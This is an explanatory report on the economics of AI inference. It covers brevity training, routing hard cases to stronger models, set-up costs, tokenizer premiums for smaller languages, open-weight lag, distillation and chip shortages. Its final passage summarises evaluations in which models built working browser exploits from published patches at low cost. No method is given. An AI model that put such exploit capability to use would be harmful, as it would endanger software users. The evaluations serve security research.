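The company DatologyAI tested whether training could make a model brief by default. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares 14 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 20 tests. DatologyAI trained some of them on data it had selected for concise, correct answers. Its model with 4 billion parameters wrote about 30 tokens per answer and was 69.1% accurate, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens and was 70.4% accurate. Qwen used 35 times as much computation per correct answer, counting only the computation needed to write the answers.

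In practice, the saving would be smaller, because both models must also process the image and the question. If these came to 1,000 tokens and each input token cost a fifth as much as an output token, the concise model would be about six and a half times cheaper per answer, rather than 36 times.

The data selection also improved accuracy. At the same answer length, DatologyAI's models were right 17.55 percentage points more often than models trained on the unselected data. After DatologyAI adjusted for length, its models scored 4 to 7 points lower than the Qwen models, which write longer answers. Long reasoning still helped in one of eight groups of abilities at 4 billion parameters and in four of eight at 2 billion. DatologyAI sells this kind of data selection, so an independent test would carry more weight.

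### Sending only the hard cases to a strong model

A company can run a cheap model on every task and pass the difficult ones to a stronger model. If x is the share it passes on, the average inference cost is:

cost = cheap model + x × strong model

In the sorting example, Haiku costs 0.0375 cents and Fable 3 cents. The combination is cheaper than using Fable for everything as long as fewer than 98.75% of messages go to Fable. But the company can afford only 0.75 cents per message, so at 95% accuracy the break-even share of hard cases is:

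x = (0.75 − 0.0375) ÷ 3 = 23.75%

Even below that share, passing messages to Fable is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 12% of them, because each transfer costs 3 cents and each prevented error saves 25 cents. Haiku gets only 5% of messages wrong, so sending a random selection to Fable would lose money. The company needs a way to recognise the messages Haiku is likely to get wrong.

Suppose the company passes a tenth of the messages to Fable, and that tenth contains four fifths of Haiku's errors. Haiku would have missorted 40% of those messages. If Fable missorts only 10% of them, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. Averaged over all messages, the better accuracy is worth 0.75 cents per message and the transfers cost 0.3 cents, for a net gain of 0.45 cents, or $4,500 over a million messages. If Haiku's errors were spread evenly across all messages and Fable still corrected three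 quarters of the errors it received, the company would lose 0.2 cents per message.

Selecting the hard cases by the cheap model's own confidence misses the errors that the model makes confidently. The company has to test the selection on messages whose correct category it already knows, including some that the cheap model classified with high confidence.

A company can also pass hard messages to a person instead of a stronger model. Nine seconds of work costs 5 cents at $20 an hour, which is more than Fable costs, but only 0.75 cents at $3 an hour. A Philippine company paying the lower wage would do better to use an employee unless Fable were considerably more accurate.

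Belotti and colleagues show roughly how much a good choice of model could improve quality. A participant who used the best model for each type of puzzle would reach 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. This is probably an overestimate, because they chose the winners from 23 models after seeing only 20 attempts at each puzzle. Choosing the right model also requires recognising the type of task, which is much easier for a sudoku than for an ambiguous complaint.

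*AI Content Moderation 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, describes a moderation system that sends only the hardest 2.5% of posts to a frontier model and costs about 1.5% as much as sending every post. If every post costs the same to judge, the system would cost at least 2.5% as much, so the two figures are inconsistent. The saving may still be large, but the 1.5% figure is a weak basis for a budget.

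### Where older software is enough

Some tasks don't need a language model. A fixed rule can recognise an order number or block a known spam link for almost nothing, and it gives the same answer every time. Statistical classifiers, which learn categories from labelled examples, can handle less regular text. Anthropic's *Ticket routing* recommends Claude over these classifiers partly because they need very large sets of labelled examples, while Claude can work from a few dozen. This advantage matters less to a company whose staff have already sorted years of support tickets by hand.

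Specialised software isn't always cheaper to buy, however. Turbo360, which helps businesses manage cloud spending, lists Microsoft's text moderation service at 38 cents per 1,000 records. A billion posts would cost $380,000, 12 times as much as Haiku with full instructions. Microsoft counts up to 1,000 characters as one record, so a platform with 100-character posts pays for ten times the text it sends. Digital Applied lists OpenAI's own moderation service as free, which makes it an obvious first filter for platforms whose rules match its 13 categories.

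### Customer service and free chat in practice

Some of the best-known large deployments are in customer service, and their results are mixed. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit, or about $1.45 per conversation if the monthly volume stayed the same. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna started recruiting human agents again but kept the assistant for routine questions.

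A single wrong answer can also be expensive. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars (roughly US$600) after the airline's chatbot gave false information about bereavement fares. If a chatbot saves a dollar per conversation, one such case in every 600 conversations cancels the saving. Tribunal cases are far rarer than that, but failures also cost money through refunds, repeat calls and lost customers.

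The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolves, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centre costs to rise, AI companies to stop subsidising prices, and customers to use AI for complicated queries that require more tokens and expensive staff. Gartner also predicts that rules guaranteeing access to a human will increase human-assisted service by 30% by 2028, so companies would have to keep paying employees as well as paying for AI.

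Today's token prices are well below that forecast. The customer conversation in the earlier table costs 52 cents on Fable, so if half of such conversations resolve the query, the inference cost per success is $1.04. On Haiku, it would be 1.3 cents at the same success rate. Gartner could be right about routine queries only if most of the $3 came from something other than tokens, or if companies used far more tokens. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark points to software that coordinates the models, systems that look up company documents, and controls on what the AI may do. These costs could plausibly reach $3 at a company with few queries, but a large company can spread much of the expense over millions of queries.

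In free consumer chat, the user checks the answer and bears most of the loss from a mistake, so the provider pays for little besides inference. It also earns very little per question. If a billion people each asked ten questions a week, with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per question, the answers would cost about $130 million a year at list prices on Haiku 5.5 and $10.4 billion on Fable 5.2. Anthropic lets free users choose Haiku but offers Fable only to paying customers. Serving costs are lower than list prices, but a provider would still need far more advertising revenue or many more subscribers to give everyone its best model for free.

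## Fields with too few tasks to repay a tailored system

Cheap tokens are little help to a buyer with only a few thousand tasks, because the cost of setting up a system doesn't shrink with the workload. Someone has to collect examples, adapt a model or write its instructions, connect it to the company's existing software, test it, and then keep it working.

### How many tasks repay the set-up

In the invented example of sorting customer messages, each message brings in 2.55 cents after running costs, so the company needs about 784,000 messages to recover the $20,000 set-up cost. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

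| Assumption | Messages needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Base case | 784,000 |
| Free inference | 727,000 |
| A model that never makes a mistake | 526,000 |
| Half the set-up cost | 392,000 |

The system also needs maintenance every year. If that costs $5,000, the company needs 196,000 messages a year to cover it. With fewer, the company would save money by switching the system off, even though it has already spent the $20,000.

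### A study of 414 vision tasks

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied when set-up costs like these are worth paying in computer vision, where software interprets images. They did this before general-purpose models took over much of this work. They used the US government's database of occupations to identify 414 tasks that a vision system could do, such as checking that a tray holds all the items it should.

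They then compared the cost of a worker with the cost of an equally accurate system:

1. They surveyed people who knew each job and asked for the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They collected about nine answers per task.
2. They estimated how many example images a system would need to reach that accuracy. Under their formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as many examples.
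3. They added the costs of engineering, training, yearly retraining and running the system for five years.
4. They compared the total with the pay that each employer spends on the task over the same five years, discounting later years by 5% a year.

Engineering is a large part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Running the model costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, so free inference would hardly change the results.

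The bakery from the first section spends $14,400 a year in its five bakers' time on checking ingredients, or about $65,000 over five years after discounting. Engineering alone for a tailored system would cost $2.87 million over the same period. The bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even, before paying for any images.

Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. The system then costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, and a bakery would still need about 55 bakers to recoup that. At the five-person bakery, maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the system saves, so the bakery would lose money even if the system cost nothing to build.

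Across the economy, 23% of the wages that firms spend on vision tasks go to tasks that would be cheaper to automate. The next table shows how that share changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker's output | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost | 33% |
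| Bare-bones system | 49% |
| One system for each task across the whole US economy | 88% |

Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of US pay, so the 23% is about 0.4% of all pay. Firm size makes a large difference, but even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Svanberg and colleagues simulated how falling system costs would affect the share of vision work worth automating. If the whole cost of a system fell by half each year, it would take until 2026 for half of vision work to be worth automating, and some would still not be worth automating by 2042. If the cost fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042. Token prices have fallen much faster than 50% a year, but the simulated cost also includes engineering and data.

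The 23% is a rough figure. The engineering costs come from one earlier project, which forecast a series of numbers and didn't involve images. The evidence behind the accuracy formula covers accuracies only up to 95%, and about 40% of the tasks need more than that. The study also leaves out systems that do only part of a worker's task.

### The 2026 update

Several of the same researchers have since extended their analysis to partial automation. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations to see how much human work it could replace at different costs. A small configuration replaced 80% of the work when there were two possible answers but only 35% when there were 500. A larger one replaced 91% with two answers and 75% with 500. Since the last part of the work is the most expensive to automate, a firm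 may do better to leave it to people.

Specialised work such as zoology is hard to automate. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time counting and identifying species, but less than half of that work is worth automating, even when a whole industry shares one system. This is because the model has to tell apart more than 250 kinds of plant or animal. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with far fewer categories, and nearly all of that work is worth automating.

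Li and colleagues find that when each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of the wages spent on vision tasks, with full automation accounting for only 2.4 percentage points of that. The figure rises to 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one.

The new study used different methods, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. It asked for the typical error rate of current workers rather than the worst acceptable one, which probably sets a higher standard. It also counts only the visual part of each task, which leaves less pay to offset the fixed cost. Because it takes its costs for engineers, data and computing from Svanberg and colleagues, it isn't independent confirmation.

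Neither study covers a company that describes a task to a general-purpose model and starts using it the same day. Svanberg and colleagues thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones, because developers lack images of most workplaces and because progress might slow. General-purpose models have kept improving since. The lack of images is a more lasting obstacle, as it was for a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photos.

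### When a prompt replaces a custom system

The developer of a general-purpose model spreads the training cost over all its customers, who may not need to collect training examples themselves. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compares two ways of finding objects in pictures, training a small detector on labelled images and prompting Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 or OpenAI's GPT-4.

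A detector that recognises 100 kinds of object costs $11,616 to set up, including $10,800 for labelling. Each image then costs about 0.004 cents, compared with 0.025 cents for Gemini, so the detector must process about 55 million images to recover its set-up cost, or roughly 150,000 a day for a year. A detector for ten kinds of object must process 7.8 million images, and a medical one, with labels from specialists, 175 million.

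These figures ignore the value of accuracy. On ordinary objects, the detector was right 91.2% of the time and Gemini 68.5%. If that difference applies to each image, the detector repays its cost much sooner when errors are expensive:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Images needed to repay the detector |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 million |
| 1 cent | 4.7 million |
| 5 cents | 1 million |
| 25 cents | 204,000 |

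If a field has few tasks but errors are expensive, the detector may not be worth building and the prompt may not be accurate enough. Both models in the test are now old, so newer general-purpose models may have narrowed the gap between the two approaches.

A prompt has a clear advantage when the categories keep changing. Al-Hamadani also tested 50 types of product that the detector had not been trained on, from wireless earbuds to archaeological tools. The detector couldn't recognise any of them, while Gemini was right 52.3% of the time and GPT-4 55.1%.

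### The costs that remain

Al-Hamadani allows only $300 for engineering, while Svanberg and colleagues allow $1.765 million. The projects differ in scale, but much of the gap comes from the work of integrating a model into a business. A prompt can replace the labelled images, but somebody still has to connect the model to the order database, decide who sees its output and train the staff.

Testing is a particular problem when tasks are rare. In the sorting example, the system no longer saves money if its accuracy falls below 92.8%. The company needs to check about 380 messages by hand to distinguish a model that is 95% accurate from one at that limit. At nine seconds each, that takes about an hour. If each check took an expert an hour at $120, the same test would cost about $45,000. A firm with 200 such cases a year would also need almost two years to collect enough of them.

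Liability doesn't shrink with volume either. A lawyer who reviews the system may charge as much for a thousand tasks as for a million.

Because these costs are hard to estimate in advance, *From Hype to ROI* (2026) calculates the most an organisation could spend on set-up and still benefit. In the sorting example, that limit is 2.55 cents per message. A clinic that expects 50,000 messages over the life of the system could spend up to $1,275, which buys less than 11 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

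The paper applies its method to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. It counts the time staff spend checking the model's output and redoing what it gets wrong. With 2026 prices and models, adoption lost money in most of the configurations tested. In the more predictable cases, the most accurate models could justify set-up spending of only about 10% of the team's normal operating costs. Letting the model work fully on its own raised that limit to 80% or 90%. Human checks therefore add to the cost of each task and also reduce how much a buyer can justify spending on set-up.

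Data from Anthropic (2025) also suggest that token costs rarely stop a business from automating a task. Among companies that pay for Claude by the token, programming and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were much more common, and more expensive tasks tended to be used more. Anthropic concludes that cost plays little part in what businesses automate. But its data cover only tasks that companies had already connected to Claude, so they can't show how many small uses companies never connected.

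### Sharing the cost among many small users

A business can also buy a finished service from a company that has already paid to build it. Garfield AI, a British firm with regulatory approval, offers legal services such as debt collection for about £2, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). A plumber with one unpaid invoice could never justify building such a system, but a provider can spread the cost of the legal and engineering work over thousands of claims.

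How much this helps depends on the cost of adding each customer. Suppose a provider builds the message-sorting system for $20,000 and sells it to firms with 50,000 messages each. Each firm's messages are worth $1,275 after running costs. If connecting a firm costs $500, $775 is left to put towards the $20,000, and the service breaks even with 26 firms.

Finding customers costs money too. Svanberg and colleagues cite a figure for business software of one successful sale in every five attempts. If each attempt costs $100, a new customer costs another $500, and the service needs 73 firms instead of 26. A firm with fewer than about 39,000 messages would never repay the $1,000 spent on it.

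One reason to treat the 88% and 99.6% as upper limits is that both assume one system can serve every firm with the same task. But the same job description can cover different work, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans. Firms may also refuse to share the data that a provider needs. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulations, much of the work becomes worth automating within a decade if the scale of shared services grows by 20% a year, but this takes several decades if it grows by 5%.

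Brookings adds that the 88% depends on providers charging competitive prices. A small field may have room for only one provider, which could then keep most of the savings. Some fields, such as research on diseases that mainly affect poor patients, may not attract any providers, and Brookings suggests public funding for those.

### Languages with few paying users

Speakers of smaller languages often need more tokens to say the same thing, and there are fewer of them to cover a developer's cost of improving the model. The extra tokens come from the tokenizer, which splits text using a vocabulary of sequences that are common in a large sample of text, usually dominated by English. It can keep a common English word whole, but it may break a word in a rare script into single characters or even smaller pieces.

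Researchers measure the difference by dividing the number of tokens in a translation by the number in the English original. A ratio of 2 doubles the cost at the same price per token. The table compares the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023 with the one it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept for GPT-5. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) provides the figures for Indian languages, based on 2,009 translated sentences. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) provides the others, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

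| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Telugu | 8.3 | 1.9 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Swahili | 2.0 | 1.4 | Câmara |
| Yoruba | 4.6 | 3.1 | Câmara |
| Amharic | 10.0 | 6.8 | Câmara |
| Guarani | 2.5 | 2.1 | Câmara |

The newer tokenizer removed most of the extra cost for Hindi and Telugu but slightly raised it for Santali, which has its own script. A language's script often affects this cost more than its number of speakers does. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that among languages with few speakers, those written in the Latin alphabet need far fewer extra tokens than those in other scripts. Yoruba is an exception, needing three times as many tokens as English despite using the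 Latin alphabet.

The choice of model can affect the token count as much as the language does. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) tested tokenizers in use that year on translated news. The typical language needed 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needed 2.4 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's. *M-GATE* (2026) also found that Google's tokenizer had the smallest token overhead, with a ratio of no more than 3.4 for any script.

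*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) gives a ratio of 7.4 for Amharic with GPT-5 and 2.5 with Google's newer Gemma 4. The ratio for N'Ko, a West African script, was close to 9 with both models. These ratios compare tokens per word rather than whole texts, so they can overstate the cost of languages that put more meaning into each word. For Zulu, Somide gives 2.3 with OpenAI's newer tokenizer and Câmara gives only 1.6.

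*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) suggests that commercial providers have done more than developers of open-weight models to support languages other than English. Bengali needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o, but 4.5 times as many with the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Gemma, which is also open-weight, avoids the higher ratios, so a buyer who wants to run a model offline doesn't have to accept them.

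A model with a lower ratio of French to English tokens can still cost more to use, because its tokenizer may split all text more finely. French needs 1.45 times as many tokens as English with recent Claude models and 1.55 times as many with DeepSeek's. But Serval counted 84,000 tokens for an English text with Claude's tokenizer, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparing models than the ratio.

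Extra tokens can also push a long conversation into a higher price band. Google charges twice as much for input to Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a conversation in French reached that limit at turn 29 and one in English at turn 41. Between those turns, each turn cost 2.8 times as much in French as in English.

Arimbur and colleagues estimate that running a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English and $3,000 in Odia. The Odia version would cost about $54 with a model from the Indian company Sarvam, whose tokenizer handles Indian languages well. Most of that saving comes from Sarvam's lower price per token, and the estimate doesn't account for any difference in answer quality.

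In the sorting example, a fivefold increase in tokens would raise the inference cost from 0.2 cents to 1 cent per message. The company would then need 1.14 million messages to break even instead of 784,000. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% alone would raise the number to 1.54 million, and both changes together would raise it to 4 million.

Models may be less accurate in these languages because developers have less text to train them on. Serval cites research on 16 African languages that found models were less accurate in the languages that needed more tokens per word. A better tokenizer alone may not fix this, since a shortage of text can cause both the lower accuracy and the higher token count.

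A tokenizer can improve with fairly little data. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the mixture contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when it contained 25% French. But putting a new tokenizer into a finished model requires retraining at least part of the model. Room in the vocabulary is also limited, which gives a developer a reason to favour the languages that bring in the most revenue. Serval's French tokenizer, for example, needs 30% to 38% more tokens for Spanish and German than Mistral's does.

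A small language can sometimes benefit from work on a larger one. Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, found that a tokenizer built for Portuguese needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best of six widely used ones. Part of the effect may come from spelling that these languages share with Portuguese. The same tokenizer couldn't represent Amharic or Hindi properly, so speakers of those languages would need a different one.

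## How quickly new abilities spread

Three overlapping delays separate the first demonstration of an AI ability from its everyday use. Another developer has to build a model with the same ability, the cost of running such a model has to fall, and organisations have to change how they work. Any business that can pay list price can use a new frontier model as soon as the developer sells it. A business whose tasks are worth a few cents each has to wait for a lower price, and someone who wants to use the ability without the developer's rules has to wait for an open-weight model that has it.

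### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analyse the first delay in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better training methods produce more ability per operation. Together they lower the cost of training a model to a given standard, so more developers can afford to reach it, which the researchers call the access effect. Under the performance effect, every developer gets a better model for the same money, including those with the most to spend.

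In this invented example, a leader spends $500 million on each model, a follower spends $50 million, and training becomes four times as efficient each year. The table shows what a model of the same ability would cost to train today.

| | Follower's model | Leader's model |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $50 million | $500 million |
| In one year | $200 million | $2 billion |
| In two years | $800 million | $8 billion |

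The follower reaches the leader's current level in about 20 months. By then, the leader has a model that would cost $5 billion to train today, so it still has a tenfold advantage. If the leader also raises its budget each year, as frontier developers have done, the follower falls further behind.

How much the lead matters depends on the task. Once the follower's model sorts messages almost perfectly, a better one adds little. But if two companies compete to trade shares or find software flaws, the one with the better model can keep winning even as both models improve.

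The calculation applies only to developers that train their own models. An ability can spread faster if the leading developer sells access to the model, releases its parameters or has them stolen.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that reached it. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

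Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found a similar delay. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

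Open-weight models are further behind in some specialised abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

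AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On short cyber tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, and on longer exercises in simulated networks it matched one from November 2025. The delay was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to the February model's.

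| Ability | Source | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Lee and Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap on the hardest tasks can be larger than these averages suggest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a joint American and British test of Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chose, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. This result can't be converted into a delay in months, because many older closed models might also have scored zero.

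Models small enough for a personal computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This finding, from August 2025, is based on tests of knowledge, science and chat, and may not hold for agents, which need much more memory. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B, a single user with 100,000 tokens of context needed 16 gigabytes for attention data alone, which is all the memory many consumer cards have.

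### What followers save through distillation

More efficient training alone is unlikely to explain such short delays. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. If better training methods explained the whole difference, they would have to cut the necessary computation by a factor of more than 150 a year. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have tuned its model for benchmarks, and it could also learn from other developers' research and models.

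Distillation is one way to learn from another model. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. To get those answers, the developer pays only for tokens, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments, expert advice and reinforcement learning that made them good.

The 13 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax would cost about $1.1 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price if each used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. That is less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on computing for R&D over four quarters.

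The follower still has to train a capable base model and pay for the chips to run it. A model also learns little from distillation about problems the stronger model can't solve, so distillation helps a follower catch up more than take the lead.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. When a rival copies an ability cheaply, these companies have less time to recover their development costs.

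Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

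The public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Moonshot released a model with the same score as Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released. That left little time to collect its answers, train on them and test the result, so Moonshot probably already had most of the ability. That ability could have come from Moonshot's own research or from distilling earlier models. Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the delay, but nobody has shown by how much.

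### How many agents the chips could run

An ability can't spread widely without enough chips to run it. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's chips could support. Production of AI chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so they calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

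Agents running today's most capable models day and night would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, so this is about 33 million to 170 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model. A buyer who can use this cheaper model therefore needs 1/58 to 1/11 as much chip capacity per agent.

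These figures measure hours, not the quality of the work. They also describe the chips manufacturers could produce by the end of 2027, and data centres might not have all of them running by then.

Customers may not want to buy that much work at current prices. Li and Bye calculate that selling only a fifth of this capacity at those prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that fifth for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut prices to between 19% and 38% of their current level. A surplus of chips would therefore make more low-value uses worth paying for by lowering prices.

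### Who gets served first in a shortage

In May 2026, the more immediate concern was a shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. For supply to keep up, the computation needed per token would have to fall by a factor of about three each year. Gundlach and colleagues measured algorithmic progress at close to that rate, so moving to smaller models of equal ability could prevent much of the shortage.

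Ordinary questions use only a small share of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's services generate about 130 million output tokens per second, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion with short prompts. Coding agents need far more capacity. If every programmer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. That could exceed the 500 million those chips can generate with very long prompts.

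In a shortage, developers can raise prices or limit each customer's use. Epoch AI expects them to reserve the largest models for the most productive work, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Customers also compete with the developer's own researchers, since R&D took more of Anthropic's computing budget than inference in 2025.

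Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of GPUs had risen about 30% that year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the price of a given ability otherwise falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, a 30% increase cancels only five to nine weeks of the decline. Such a shortage slightly delays people waiting to use an existing ability, but it can make the newest models unaffordable for longer.

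Companies that host open-weight models are more exposed because they sell tokens at close to the cost of running the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share would double in two and a half years if their capacity grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold. Other companies would then compete for a smaller share of the chips.

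The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Users elsewhere can buy tokens from American data centres, but only if the seller, the US government and their own government allow it.

### Cost compared with organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, a lower token price should make little difference to an organisation that has not yet decided who may use AI and who checks its work.

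Differences between firms support part of this argument. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 17% of small firms, 30% of medium-sized firms and 55% of large firms used AI in 2025. Small firms can buy tokens at the same list prices as large ones, so those prices can't explain the gap. Set-up costs are a greater burden for small firms and probably explain some of it. The survey also exaggerates the gap because it counts any use of AI by a firm, and large firms have more departments that might try it.

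Adoption also varies widely between countries. The share of firms using AI ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania, according to Eurostat. Wages are lower in Romania, so automation saves less money there. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. The United States has high wages and most of the world's AI chips, so neither explains its lower adoption.

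More recent data show that people can adopt AI quickly when they don't need their organisation to change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. A mathematician can start using a model without asking permission, and can often check the result. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Some of the increase in mathematics may reflect greater openness about using AI, and OpenAI's researchers are not typical employees.

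The rise in mathematics is hard to attribute to lower token prices, because AI also became much better at mathematics in 2026. A new capability can change some kinds of work within months, which qualifies the argument of Kapoor and his co-authors. Epoch AI also reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled.

For professional work, organisational change seems a greater obstacle than inference cost. If token prices were the main obstacle, many more businesses should have moved to the cheapest models. Few businesses on Ramp use open or Chinese models, though security concerns and the work of switching also discourage them.

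Price matters more for bulk tasks worth a few cents each. A company with a working system may only need to switch to a cheaper model and test it before processing ten times as many messages, though one without such a system still has to pay to set one up.

### What cheap access means for misuse

Inference costs matter more to some criminals than to most businesses. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an attacker can often test automatically whether it works. A failed attempt costs little beyond the tokens. Checking (h) and losses from failure (L) in the first section's condition are therefore close to zero, so inference makes up much more of the total cost.

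*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. An attacker who used one on 10,000 computers would spend about 10 cents per computer, not counting the cost of reaching the victims and making money from the attack. If inference costs fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, the same exploit would cost about $77 to $200 a year later.

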